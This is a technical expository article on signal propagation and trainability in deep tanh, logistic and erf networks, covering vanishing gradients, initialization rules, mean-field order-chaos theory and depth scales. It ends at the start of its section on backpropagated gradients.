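# Signal propagation and the trainability of deep sigmoidal networks

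## Sigmoidal networks and the difficulty of depth

Signal propagation is the study of how an input changes as it passes through the layers of a neural network, and how the error signal used in training changes on its way back. Most of the theory concerns networks before training, when the weights are still random. Its practical aim is to predict trainability, meaning whether gradient descent will fit a network to its training data within a given number of steps. Depth is the main obstacle, and it caused the most difficulty in networks with S-shaped activation functions such as tanh and the logistic function. Before 2006, attempts to train such networks with many layers mostly failed.

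### Layers, weights and training

A fully connected network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units, the neurons. A neuron takes the output of every neuron in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant of its own, the bias. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function, to this sum. The sum before φ acts on it is the neuron's pre-activation; the value afterwards is its activation. Write z_i^l for the pre-activation of neuron i in layer l, W_ij^l for the weight on its connection from neuron j below, and b_i^l for its bias. Then

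z_i^l = Σ_j W_ij^l φ(z_j^(l−1)) + b_i^l.

The first layer takes in the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the last produces the output. The layers between them are called hidden layers. Without φ, the network would reduce to a single linear map, however many layers it had.

If all the weights in a network started out equal, every neuron in a layer would compute the same thing and receive the same correction throughout training, so practitioners draw the starting values at random. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) analyses networks in which every weight is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width (the number of neurons per layer), and every bias from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_b². Dividing by N stops each neuron's sum of N weighted inputs from growing with the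 width. The weight variance σ_w² and the bias variance σ_b² then describe the whole random initialization.

Gradient descent improves on that start. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, and each training step moves every weight and bias a little way against the derivative of the loss with respect to it. The size of the move is the derivative times a constant, the learning rate. Backpropagation is the procedure for computing all these derivatives, and it runs from the output back to the input, one layer at a time, by the chain rule. If δ_i^l is the derivative of the loss with respect to z_i^l, then

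δ_i^l = φ′(z_i^l) Σ_j W_ji^(l+1) δ_j^(l+1),

and the derivative for the weight W_ij^l is δ_i^l times the activation φ(z_j^(l−1)) that the weight multiplies. Each step back therefore multiplies the error signal by a slope of φ and by a layer's worth of weights. Most of the trouble with depth comes from repeating that multiplication.

### The sigmoidal family

A sigmoidal function is bounded, increasing and S-shaped. "Sigmoid" often means the logistic function alone, but the family is wider.

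| Function | Formula | Range | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| logistic | 1/(1+e^(−x)) | 0 to 1 | 1/4, at x = 0 |
| tanh | (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)) | −1 to 1 | 1, at x = 0 |
| erf | (2/√π) ∫₀ˣ e^(−t²) dt | −1 to 1 | 2/√π ≈ 1.13, at x = 0 |
| hard tanh | x, cut off at −1 and 1 | −1 to 1 | 1, between −1 and 1 |

The logistic function is a shifted and rescaled tanh, equal to (1 + tanh(x/2))/2. Halving the height and doubling the width reduce the slope at the origin from 1 to 1/4, and the upward shift gives the function a non-zero mean, which causes further difficulties.

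All four functions saturate, meaning that they flatten far from zero. The slope of the logistic function is 0.25 at x = 0, about 0.10 at x = 2 and under 0.007 at x = 5. Tanh is steeper at zero but flattens faster, with a slope of 0.07 at 2 and about 0.0002 at 5, while hard tanh has a slope of exactly zero beyond ±1. When a neuron is deep in its flat region, its output barely changes with its input, and it passes back almost no error signal.

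### Why a product of slopes vanishes or explodes

Take the simplest deep network, with a single neuron in each of L layers. By the chain rule, the derivative of the last pre-activation with respect to the first is

∂z^L/∂z^1 = w^2 φ′(z^1) × w^3 φ′(z^2) × … × w^L φ′(z^(L−1)).

Each layer multiplies the gradient by one factor, a weight times the slope of the activation function. Twenty factors of 1.5 multiply to about 3,300, and twenty factors of 0.5 to about one millionth. Unless the factors average very near 1, the product shrinks toward zero or grows toward infinity exponentially with depth. Researchers call these outcomes vanishing and exploding gradients.

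Over 20 layers, the slopes of the logistic function contribute a factor of at most (1/4)^20, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. To offset this, the weights would need a geometric mean magnitude of 4 while every pre-activation stayed close to 0, the only place where the slope reaches 1/4. This is possible with w = 4 and b = −2, where an activation of 1/2 gives a pre-activation of 0 and hence an activation of 1/2 again, so each factor is exactly 1. But the balance is delicate. With no bias and an input activation of 1, the factor w φ′(w) peaks at about 0.22, near w = 1.5, then falls towards zero as the weight grows, because the larger weight pushes the neuron into its flat region.

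In a wide layer, many random terms of both signs partly cancel, and the gradient typically changes by a factor of σ_w times the root-mean-square slope. The logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so a logistic network needs σ_w² of at least 16 to hold its gradients steady. With σ_w² = 1, its gradients shrink by at least a factor of 4 per layer. Tanh has a slope of 1 at the origin, so its factor starts much closer to 1.

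When the gradient vanishes, the weights of the lowest layers barely change during training, so the layers above them still receive a random transformation of the input. Raising the learning rate does not fix this, because it enlarges the steps of all layers by the same factor. When the gradient explodes, the lowest layers take steps so large that they destroy whatever the network had learned.

### From vanishing gradients to ReLU

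Researchers first noticed the problem in recurrent networks, which apply the same layer at every step of a sequence, so that a hundred time steps amount to a hundred layers with shared weights. Hochreiter (1991) analysed how error signals decay in such networks in *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, a diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. In *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, Hochreiter later argued that, with the logistic function, the error shrinks exponentially along any path whose weights all stay below 4 in size, and that larger weights do not prevent this because they saturate the neurons. On a task that required a network to remember the first symbol of a sequence until the end, one gradient method succeeded in up to 78% of trials when the gap was 4 steps and in none when it was 10. The long short-term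 memory network (LSTM), which carries its memory forward by addition and so keeps the error from shrinking, succeeded in every trial at 100 steps.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that poorly chosen weights are not the only cause of the conflict. They studied a single tanh neuron that feeds back into itself. With a feedback weight above 1, the neuron has two stable states, one positive and one negative, and can store one bit despite noise. Training it to set that bit became extremely difficult as the sequence grew longer. They explained this difficulty with a general theorem. If a recurrent system stores information robustly, the derivative of its present state with respect to a past state must shrink exponentially as the time between the two states grows.

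In 2006, researchers found a workaround for feedforward networks, where each layer has its own weights. They first fitted the layers to the data without using labels, a procedure known as unsupervised pre-training, and then trained the whole network on its task. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) investigated why plain gradient descent from random weights did so much worse. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on four image datasets and recorded each layer's activations during training.

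In the logistic network with four hidden layers, the activations of the top hidden layer dropped almost at once to 0, the flat lower end of the function, and stayed there until around epoch 100. With five hidden layers, they never recovered. Glorot and Bengio hypothesized that the top layer's activations at first carry no useful information about the right answer, so the quickest way to reduce the loss is to rely on the output biases and push those activations towards 0. This is harmless for tanh, which is steepest at 0, but it saturates the logistic function and cuts off the gradient to the layers below. If they are right, the failure develops in the early steps of training and is not fully visible in the random starting weights, so a theory that considers only those weights may miss part of it.

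Tanh networks avoided that problem, but their hidden layers saturated one after another, starting with the first. Glorot and Bengio could not explain why. They did find a fault in the usual initialisation, which drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n for a layer with n inputs. This gives the weights a variance of 1/(3n), or σ_w² = 1/3, so in a network operating near the linear part of tanh, the variance of the back-propagated gradient falls by a factor of three at every layer. The weight variance must be one over the number of inputs to keep the forward signal steady, but one over the number of outputs to keep the backward signal steady. Their rule is a compromise between the two. The test errors, in percent, for networks with five hidden layers were as follows.

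| | Shapeset-3×2 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic, customary start | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |
| tanh, customary start | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.9 | 70.58 |
| tanh, Glorot and Bengio's rule | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |

Shapeset-3×2 consists of artificial pictures of one or two geometric shapes in nine classes. Random guessing would be wrong 89% of the time, and the logistic network did barely better. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same network was only about half a percentage point worse than the others. How much depth hurts performance evidently depends on the task as well as the network.

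Three rules for the variance of the initial weights have since become standard, for a layer with n inputs and m outputs:

- the LeCun rule, after Yann LeCun: 1/n;
- the Glorot rule, also known as Xavier initialisation: 2/(n + m);
- the He rule, for rectified linear units: 2/n.

In a network of constant width the LeCun and Glorot rules coincide at σ_w² = 1, and the He rule gives σ_w² = 2.

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), replaced sigmoidal functions in most deep networks. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the slopes along any path of active neurons multiply to exactly 1. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot and colleagues found that, with large labelled datasets, deep rectifier networks reached their best performance without unsupervised pre-training.

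ReLU removes the activation slopes from the product that scales the gradient, but the weights remain. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) pointed out that a factor of β per layer still becomes β^L after L layers. They calculated that, in a ten-layer image network whose weights all had a standard deviation of 0.01, the gradient passed back from the tenth layer to the second would be about 17,000 times smaller than under their own rule. That rule doubles the weight variance because ReLU zeroes negative inputs, which halves the mean square of the signal. A 30-layer ReLU network converged with this rule but stalled completely with the Glorot rule, while a 22-layer network converged with either.

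### Where saturating functions remain in use

Sigmoidal functions are still used as gates. The logistic function suits this role because its output lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying another signal by it controls that signal's strength. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compares some 30 ways of adding gates to attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. It reports the largest gains from a logistic gate placed after attention, in models of up to 15 billion parameters. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) puts such a gate on every attention head. These gates scale what a layer adds to a running sum, so the main signal does not pass through one logistic function after another and the (1/4)^20 calculation does not apply.

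Some transformers also use tanh. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces the layers that rescale signals to a standard size with γ tanh(αx) + β, whose constants the model learns. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), erf performed better than tanh in this role, even when tanh was stretched to resemble erf. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) analyses how signals travel through such models before training.

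The difficulty of training deep sigmoidal networks persists most directly in physics-informed neural networks, which are often plain fully connected stacks. Such a network represents the solution of a differential equation, and its loss measures how far its output is from satisfying the equation at sample points. Computing that loss requires derivatives of the output with respect to the input, often second derivatives. The second derivative of ReLU is zero wherever it exists, so a ReLU network cannot represent the physics of a second-order equation, according to *Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026). Tanh is the standard choice. In *Solving the Elastic Wave Equation with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), tanh gave better convergence and accuracy than the logistic function and swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. However, the review *Beyond Data-Driven* (2026) identifies vanishing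 gradients as a risk when tanh networks become very deep.

The Glorot rule, still the usual initialization for these networks, does not remove that risk. In *Robust Weight Initialization for Tanh Neural Networks with Fixed Point Analysis*, Lee, Choi and Kim (2024) passed 3,000 inputs through untrained 10,000-layer tanh networks initialized with the Glorot rule and found that the activations shrank towards zero. They also trained networks with 20 hidden layers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Widening the layers from 128 to 512 neurons lowered accuracy from 23.8% to 17.7% under the Glorot rule. With their own initialization, a near-identity matrix plus a little noise, accuracy fell only from 24.9% to 22.8%.

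Lee and colleagues saw the activations shrink in a forward pass through a network with random weights, before any training. The initialization rules of LeCun, Glorot and He also come from calculations about random weights, though Glorot and Bengio's treats tanh as linear. A fuller calculation would keep the nonlinearity and include the bias variance and the depth. Given φ, σ_w², σ_b² and the number of layers, can one tell before training whether a deep sigmoidal network will learn?

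## How signals travel forward: size, similarity and the critical line

The individual weights are random, but the overall state of a wide layer barely depends on which weights were drawn. Two numbers describe most of that state, the size of the pre-activations and the similarity between the pre-activations of two different inputs. A fixed formula computes these numbers for each layer from their values in the previous one, so following a signal through a hundred random layers means applying the same function a hundred times. Physicists call this approach, which replaces many interacting parts with averages, mean-field theory. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) worked it out for deep feedforward networks with a general activation function in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*.

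### Why the pre-activations are Gaussian

Fix one input and suppose, for the moment, that the activations of layer l−1 are known. Each pre-activation z_i^l is then a sum of N independent Gaussian weights, each multiplied by a known number, plus a Gaussian bias. Sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian, so z_i^l has exactly a Gaussian distribution, with mean zero and variance

σ_w² · (1/N) Σ_j φ(z_j^(l−1))² + σ_b².

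Since every neuron has its own weights and bias, the neurons of layer l are also independent of one another, given the layer below.

The pre-activations in the first hidden layer are exactly Gaussian at any width because the input is fixed, as *Dropout Universality* (2026) notes. In later layers, the variance depends on the random layer below and so differs slightly from one random network to the next. The pre-activations there follow a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. But the variance contains an average over N neurons, and by the law of large numbers the relative fluctuations of this average shrink as N grows, in proportion to 1/√N. At infinite width the variance is the same in every network, so the mixture becomes a single Gaussian. The histogram of pre-activations across the neurons of one network then matches the distribution of a single neuron across many networks, a property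 that physicists call self-averaging.

*On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) traces the Gaussian approximation to Radford Neal's 1995 work on networks with one hidden layer, which two groups extended to many layers in 2018. *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (2025) proves that the distance between a wide network and its Gaussian limit shrinks as the inverse of the width. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also covers independent random weights that are not Gaussian, as long as their moments are finite and the slope of φ is bounded, as it is for every function in the sigmoidal family. The theory therefore also applies to the uniform weights that Glorot and Bengio used.

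Deviations from the approximation grow with depth, roughly in proportion to L/N, so the theory is most accurate when the network is much wider than it is deep. From here on, the width is infinite unless a number is given.

### The size of a signal

Let q^l be the signal variance of layer l, the mean square of its pre-activations for a given input. The variance formula above contains the average of φ² over the neurons of the previous layer. Those neurons are Gaussian with variance q^(l−1), so a Gaussian average can replace the sum:

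q^l = σ_w² E[φ(√q^(l−1) Z)²] + σ_b².

Here Z is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and E denotes the average over Z. The recursion starts from q^1 = σ_w² q^0 + σ_b², where q^0 is the mean square of the input's entries, and it depends on the input only through q^0. The recursion's right-hand side, written F(q), is called the variance map.

When q is small, tanh is nearly the identity and F(q) ≈ σ_w² q + σ_b², a straight line with slope σ_w². When q is large, most neurons output values near +1 or −1, and F levels off at σ_w² + σ_b². In between, the curve rises with decreasing slope. Where it meets the diagonal F(q) = q, the signal variance stays the same from one layer to the next, and this variance is the steady value q*.

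Poole and colleagues distinguish three cases for tanh. Without bias and with σ_w² below 1, the curve starts at the origin and stays under the diagonal, so q* = 0 and every input shrinks toward zero. Without bias and with σ_w² above 1, zero becomes unstable, and small inputs grow and large ones shrink toward a second, positive steady value. With any bias, the only steady value is positive, and the signal cannot die out however small the weights are, because each layer adds variance.

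If the activation function is bounded, the signal variance has at least one steady value. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2018), in *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if φ never exceeds M in size, F maps everything into the interval from σ_b² to σ_b² + σ_w² M², and an increasing continuous function that does this must cross the diagonal. They also show that all inputs converge to the same q*, whatever their size, if σ_w² < 1/M_φ, where M_φ is the largest value that E[|φ′² + φφ″|] takes over all signal variances. For tanh, M_φ is 1, so this condition guarantees convergence only below σ_w² = 1, where the interesting settings begin. Beyond that point, convergence has to be argued from the shape of F.

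In Poole and colleagues' calculations for tanh, the signal variance often comes within one percent of its steady value in about four layers, and simulations of single random networks with 1,000 neurons per layer matched the predicted curves. So after a few layers, the signal variance in a random tanh network barely depends on the size of the input. Any remaining information that is useful for telling inputs apart must be in the relation between their pre-activations.

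### The similarity of two signals

When two inputs, a and b, pass through the same network, the weights and biases are the same for both, so their pre-activations at a given neuron form a correlated Gaussian pair. The covariance q_ab^l is the average of z_i^l(a) z_i^l(b) over the neurons in layer l. The correlation is c^l = q_ab^l / √(q_a^l q_b^l), which equals 1 when the two signals point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal.

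The argument that gave the variance map also gives the covariance, with φ(u₁)φ(u₂) in place of φ²:

q_ab^l = σ_w² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²,

where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussians with the variances and correlation of the layer before. Since sizes settle within a few layers, set both variances to q* and divide by it. The result is a map for the correlation alone, c^l = f(c^(l−1)), with

f(c) = (σ_w² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²)/q*,  u₁ = √q* Z₁,  u₂ = √q* (c Z₁ + √(1−c²) Z₂),

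and Z₁, Z₂ independent standard Gaussians.

If c = 1, then u₂ = u₁, the average becomes E[φ(√q* Z)²], and the numerator is F(q*), which equals q*. So f(1) = 1 for every activation function and every choice of variances, which means identical signals stay identical. Whether nearly identical signals stay together depends on the slope of f at c = 1.

To find the slope, differentiate with respect to c, which appears only in u₂:

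f′(c) = (σ_w²/√q*) E[φ(u₁) φ′(u₂) (Z₁ − c Z₂/√(1−c²))].

For a Gaussian variable, E[Z g(Z)] = E[g′(Z)], by integration by parts. Applied to Z₁, this rule produces √q* E[φ′(u₁)φ′(u₂)] + c√q* E[φ(u₁)φ″(u₂)]. Applied to the Z₂ term, it produces −c√q* E[φ(u₁)φ″(u₂)], which cancels the second piece. What remains is

f′(c) = σ_w² E[φ′(u₁)φ′(u₂)],

and at c = 1

χ1 = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* Z)²].

χ1 is the weight variance times the mean squared slope of the activation function, taken over the pre-activations of a settled layer. Once the sizes have settled, the mean squared difference between the pre-activations for two inputs is 2q*(1−c), so near c = 1 each layer multiplies the squared distance between the inputs by χ1. Poole and colleagues confirm this separately by showing that the next layer multiplies the squared length of a small random disturbance to a layer's pre-activations by χ1 on average.

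### Order, chaos and the line between them

If f is convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards, χ1 determines what eventually happens to the correlation. The second derivative of f is σ_w² q* E[φ″(u₁)φ″(u₂)], and Hayou and colleagues proved in 2018 that this is not negative for c between 0 and 1 when φ is an odd, bounded, S-shaped function such as tanh.

If χ1 is below 1, the graph of f is less steep than the diagonal at the point (1, 1). Because f is convex, its graph lies above the diagonal everywhere to the left of that point, so each layer raises the correlation until it reaches 1. In this regime, called the ordered phase, any two inputs end up producing the same pre-activations, and the network's output is practically constant. Hayou and colleagues plotted the outputs of random ReLU and tanh networks in this phase, with 20 layers of 300 neurons and two-dimensional inputs, and the surfaces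 were almost flat.

If χ1 is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. The graph passes below the diagonal just to the left of c = 1, and two nearly identical signals become less similar with depth. For tanh with some bias, f(0) = σ_b²/q* is positive, so the graph starts above the diagonal and must cross it once between 0 and 1, at a point c*. The correlation between any two distinct inputs converges to c*. In the limit of infinite width and depth, even nearly identical inputs give outputs with correlation c*, so, as Hayou and colleagues remark, the network computes a function that is discontinuous everywhere.

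The settings with χ1 = 1 form the boundary between order and chaos, called the critical line or the edge of chaos. Poole and colleagues explain its position by two opposing effects. Each neuron's bias is the same for both inputs, which makes their signals more similar. Strong weights push the pre-activations into the curved part of φ, where the nonlinearity makes the signals less similar. With the bias variance fixed, raising the weight variance moves a tanh network from order to chaos, and c* then falls from 1 towards 0, reaching 0 only when there is no bias.

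Chaos here has a constructive side, which was the point of their paper. They sent a circle of inputs through random tanh networks with σ_b = 0.3 and watched its image at layers 5 and 10. In the ordered phase it contracted towards a point; in the chaotic phase it grew into a long tangle. The squared speed along the curve gains a factor χ1 per layer, so the length grows by √χ1. Magnifying a circle makes it longer but also flatter, in proportion, so that its total amount of turning stays the same. In a chaotic network the bend in φ adds new curvature in every layer. The squared curvature κ² (in units scaled to the width) follows

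κ² → κ²/χ1 + 3χ2/χ1²,  χ2 = σ_w² E[φ″(√q* Z)²],

and settles at a positive value while the length keeps increasing. The total turning therefore grows exponentially with depth. A network with a single hidden layer cannot match this, since in the same units the length of its curve grows at most as the square root of its width. Poole and colleagues conclude that depth buys expressive power even in random networks. How hard such functions are to train is a separate matter.

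### Two depth scales

The phase determines where signals end up, but in a network of fixed depth, how fast they get there matters more. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated this speed by expanding the two maps around their steady values.

Write q^l = q* + ε^l. To first order, one layer multiplies ε by the slope of the variance map, and the integration rule used above turns that slope into

F′(q*) = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* Z)² + φ(√q* Z)φ″(√q* Z)] = χ1 + σ_w² E[φφ″].

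Repeated multiplication by a constant gives exponential decay, ε^l ∼ e^(−l/ξ_q), with the depth scale ξ_q = −1/ln F′(q*). For the correlation the multiplier is the slope of f at its own resting point, so |c^l − c*| ∼ e^(−l/ξ_c) with

ξ_c = −1/ln(σ_w² E[φ′(u₁)φ′(u₂)]),

where u₁ and u₂ have correlation c*. In the ordered phase, c* = 1 and the formula becomes ξ_c = −1/ln χ1. After five depth scales less than one percent of the initial difference is left.

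As χ1 approaches 1, its logarithm approaches 0 and ξ_c grows without limit, so information about how similar two inputs were can travel arbitrarily deep. ξ_q stays finite because F′(q*) contains the extra term E[φφ″]. Tanh is concave where its output is positive and convex where its output is negative, so φφ″ is never positive and F′(q*) stays below χ1. The size of a signal therefore still settles exponentially fast on the critical line, where χ1 is exactly 1.

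Schoenholz and colleagues checked both formulas by iterating the maps for tanh, from a starting variance of 0.8 and a starting correlation of 0.6, with σ_w² between 0.1 and 3 and σ_b² between 0.01 and 0.3. They fitted exponentials to the maps' approach to their fixed points, and the fitted depth scales agreed well with the predicted ones. ξ_c rose sharply at the critical line, while ξ_q stayed finite and much shorter throughout. This tests the expansion against the mean-field maps. Evidence that the maps describe actual networks comes from simulations by Poole and colleagues, in which correlations took about 20 layers to settle while sizes took 4.

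Size and similarity thus converge at very different rates, and only the slower one, similarity, marks the critical line. *Deep Information Propagation* introduced these depth scales and uses the one for similarity, ξ_c, to predict which networks will train, though that prediction needs a separate argument.

### Which activation functions have a critical line

A point on the critical line must satisfy two equations at once. The signal variance must be steady, q = σ_w² E[φ²] + σ_b², and the stretch factor must be one, σ_w² E[φ′²] = 1, with both averages taken at variance q. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, solves them in the simplest way, by choosing q* first and reading off the variances:

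σ_w² = 1/E[φ′(√q* Z)²],  σ_b² = q* − E[φ(√q* Z)²]/E[φ′(√q* Z)²].

Increasing q* from zero traces out the critical line. For tanh, one point on it is (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1.95, 0.09). In a network of finite width, the line lies at a slightly larger weight variance, and Caesar's paper is mainly about this shift.

Users usually have the reverse problem of finding the weight variance that matches a given bias variance, if one exists. The 2019 paper by Hayou and colleagues treats this problem rigorously and defines the critical line more strictly than by χ1 = 1 alone. It requires that, for a given setting (σ_b, σ_w), the variance of every input below some positive size converges to the same limit q. The critical line is the set of settings that meet this requirement and satisfy σ_w² E[φ′(√q Z)²] = 1. Without the requirement, χ1 would have no definite value, because it depends on q.

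Their existence theorem concerns functions that have a derivative, with φ and φ′ both square-integrable under the Gaussian average, and that are not ReLU-like, that is, not made of two straight pieces joined at zero. It assumes that

- φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) ≠ 0;
- E[φ(√x Z)²] does not decrease as the variance x grows;
- E[φ′(√x Z)²] does not increase as x grows.

Let R(x) = E[φ(√x Z)²]/E[φ′(√x Z)²]. When φ(0) = 0, φ is the integral of its slope from zero, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives R(x) ≤ x, with equality at a positive x only for ReLU-like functions. The bias variance from Caesar's formula, q* − R(q*), is therefore never negative. The theorem doesn't cover the logistic function, which, unlike tanh, is 1/2 rather than 0 at zero. The condition φ′(0) ≠ 0 ensures that R(0) = 0, which gives the line a starting point. The second assumption makes the variance map increasing, so small signals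 grow until they reach the first steady value. The third ensures that this value is the q that solves the critical equations, rather than a smaller one at which χ1 has a different value.

Under these conditions a critical point exists for every σ_b below a limit σ_max, whose square is the largest value that x − R(x) reaches. The paper gives an algorithm for finding it. Start with q = 0 and repeat

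q ← σ_b² + R(q)

until q stops changing; then set σ_w = 1/√E[φ′(√q Z)²]. The weight variance cancels out of R, so no guess for it is necessary, and each step needs only two one-dimensional integrals.

On the critical line, F′(q) = 1 + σ_w² E[φφ″]. For swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, E[φφ″] is positive when the signal is small, so F′ exceeds 1, the variance moves away from the required steady value, and there are no critical points with a small positive bias variance. For tanh, E[φφ″] is negative, which keeps ξ_q short and guarantees that the variance settles at the critical q*.

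#### Every bias variance for tanh, one point for ReLU

For the functions that Hayou and colleagues call tanh-like, σ_max is infinite, so every bias variance has a critical weight variance. A tanh-like function is bounded, increasing, zero at the origin, concave for positive inputs and convex for negative ones, and its slope falls no faster than some exponential e^(−α|x|). The slope condition implies that E[φ′(√x Z)²] falls no faster than a multiple of 1/√x. Since φ is bounded, R(x) then grows at most like √x, so x − R(x) grows without bound.

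The condition on the tails is sufficient but stronger than necessary. Erf and hard tanh both fail it, because the slope of erf falls like e^(−x²), faster than any exponential, and hard tanh has zero slope beyond ±1. Yet a Gaussian of standard deviation √x places a share of its mass proportional to 1/√x in a fixed interval around zero, where the slope of both functions is substantial, and this is enough for the proof. The formulas in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2018) support this. The critical weight variance is 1/erf(1/√(2q*)) for hard tanh and √(1+πq*) for a rescaled erf, and both networks have an entire critical curve.

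ReLU behaves differently because scaling its input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. Half of a zero-mean Gaussian signal is positive, so E[φ²] = q/2 and E[φ′²] = 1/2 for every q. The stretch factor is therefore χ1 = σ_w²/2, and criticality requires σ_w² = 2. The variance map is then q → q + σ_b², so any nonzero σ_b² makes the variance grow without limit. This leaves only (σ_w², σ_b²) = (2, 0), the setting used by the He rule. Even this point fails the strict definition, because each input keeps its own variance and there is no common limit. Hayou and colleagues therefore call it the weak edge of chaos, but otherwise treat it as critical.

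So the initialization of a ReLU network has no free parameter, while that of a tanh network has one, q* or equivalently σ_b, which the condition χ1 = 1 does not fix.

### The end of the line

The lower end of the tanh critical line is the point (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1, 0), which the LeCun and Glorot rules prescribe for a network of constant width without random biases. At this point q* = 0 and F′(0) = σ_w² φ′(0)² = 1, so ξ_q is infinite as well and the exponential analysis breaks down.

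The next term in the expansion decides what happens. For small x, tanh² x ≈ x² − (2/3)x⁴, and the fourth moment of a Gaussian with variance q is 3q², so

q^(l+1) ≈ q^l − 2(q^l)².

Taking reciprocals turns this into 1/q^(l+1) ≈ 1/q^l + 2. The reciprocal grows by 2 per layer, and after many layers

q^l ≈ 1/(2l),

regardless of the size of the input. After 50 layers the signal variance is about 0.01 and a typical pre-activation about 0.1. The signal fades, but far more slowly than at σ_w² = 0.9, say, where it would lose at least a tenth of its variance in every layer. The 10,000-layer networks in which Lee, Choi and Kim saw activations shrink under the Glorot rule fit this picture, although the formula assumes a width much greater than the depth.

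Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, use the name "critical point" only for this end of the line. They treat the rest of the line as a different regime because the variance there still converges exponentially. At the end point, signals become so small that tanh is almost the identity, and a linear layer without bias preserves correlations. The correlation therefore converges to a value that still depends on the original inputs. At every other point of the line, however, it rises slowly to 1, at a rate that has to be derived by analysing the critical line.

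The description of the ordered phase has an exception when there is no bias and σ_w² is below 1. In that case χ1 is below 1 and the distance between two inputs goes to zero, but their sizes go to zero at the same rate, so their correlation need not approach 1. χ1 < 1 implies that all inputs come to look alike only if q* is positive. The exception has little practical use because the signal decays exponentially there, so Combette and colleagues regard only the end point as controllable.

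Signal sizes in a tanh network settle slowly only very close to this end. Near it, ξ_q is about 1/(2q*), and expanding Caesar's formula gives σ_b² ≈ (4/3)q*³, so q* falls only as the cube root of the bias variance. Even at σ_b² = 0.01, the smallest value Schoenholz and colleagues tried, q* is still above 0.2.

### A worked example with erf

For tanh the Gaussian averages need numerical integration. The function φ(x) = erf(√π x/2), which Pennington and colleagues also use, looks much like tanh, runs from −1 to 1 with slope 1 at the origin, and allows everything to be written down:

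- E[φ²] = (2/π) arcsin(πq/(2+πq));
- E[φ′²] = 1/√(1+πq), so χ1 = σ_w²/√(1+πq*);
- f(c) = (σ_w² (2/π) arcsin(πq*c/(2+πq*)) + σ_b²)/q*.

Differentiating the variance map gives F′(q) = 2σ_w²/((2+πq)√(1+πq)). This decreases as q grows, so the map is concave and, with some bias, has exactly one steady value. At that value F′(q*) = χ1/(1+πq*/2). The two depth scales differ because the size converges faster than small differences do, by a factor of 1+πq*/2 in every layer.

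For q* = 0.5, the critical weight variance is √(1+π/2) ≈ 1.603. Since E[φ²] ≈ 0.290, the bias variance is 0.5 − 1.603 × 0.290 ≈ 0.035, so the point (1.603, 0.035) is on the critical line. Similarly, q* = 0.1 gives (1.146, 0.0006) and q* = 1 gives (2.035, 0.148). The algorithm of Hayou and colleagues works in the opposite direction, recovering q* = 0.5 from σ_b² = 0.035. Starting at q = 0, it needs about thirty steps to come within one percent, because R is close to the identity when q is small.

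Now hold the bias variance at 0.035 and vary the weights.

| σ_w² | q* | ξ_q (layers) | χ1 | c* | ξ_c (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 2.2 | 0.89 | 1 | 8.6 |
| 1.603 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.775 | 1.4 | 1.08 | 0.53 | 17 |

With σ_w² = 1.2, the variance of an input falls from 1 to 0.54, 0.40, 0.34, 0.30 and 0.29 over the next five layers and converges to 0.26. If two inputs start at this steady variance with correlation 0.6, their correlation rises to 0.89 after 10 layers and 0.965 after 20. After 50 layers it is only about 0.001 below 1, so the two inputs are almost indistinguishable. At σ_w² = 1.603, on the critical line, the correlation of the same pair is still about 0.13 below 1 after 50 layers.

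The chaotic setting is only mildly chaotic. Going from σ_w² = 1.2 to 2 multiplies the weight variance by 1.67 but raises χ1 only by a factor of 1.21, because the larger signal pushes more neurons into the flat parts of φ and lowers the mean squared slope. With χ1 = 1.08, two inputs with correlation 0.99 need more than thirty layers to fall to 0.9, and the length of a curve of inputs doubles about every 18 layers. The correlation still eventually converges to 0.53, as it does for two inputs that start out uncorrelated.

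## Gradients on the way back

Each layer of a random network multiplies a small squared distance between two inputs by χ1. During backpropagation, it multiplies the squared error signal by the same factor. Schoenholz and colleagues derived the backward result by following the mean square of the error signal from layer to layer, as the variance map does for the forward signal.

### One factor per layer

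Start from the backpropagation rule:

δ_i^l = φ′(z_i^l) Σ_j W_ji^(l+1) δ_j^(l+1).

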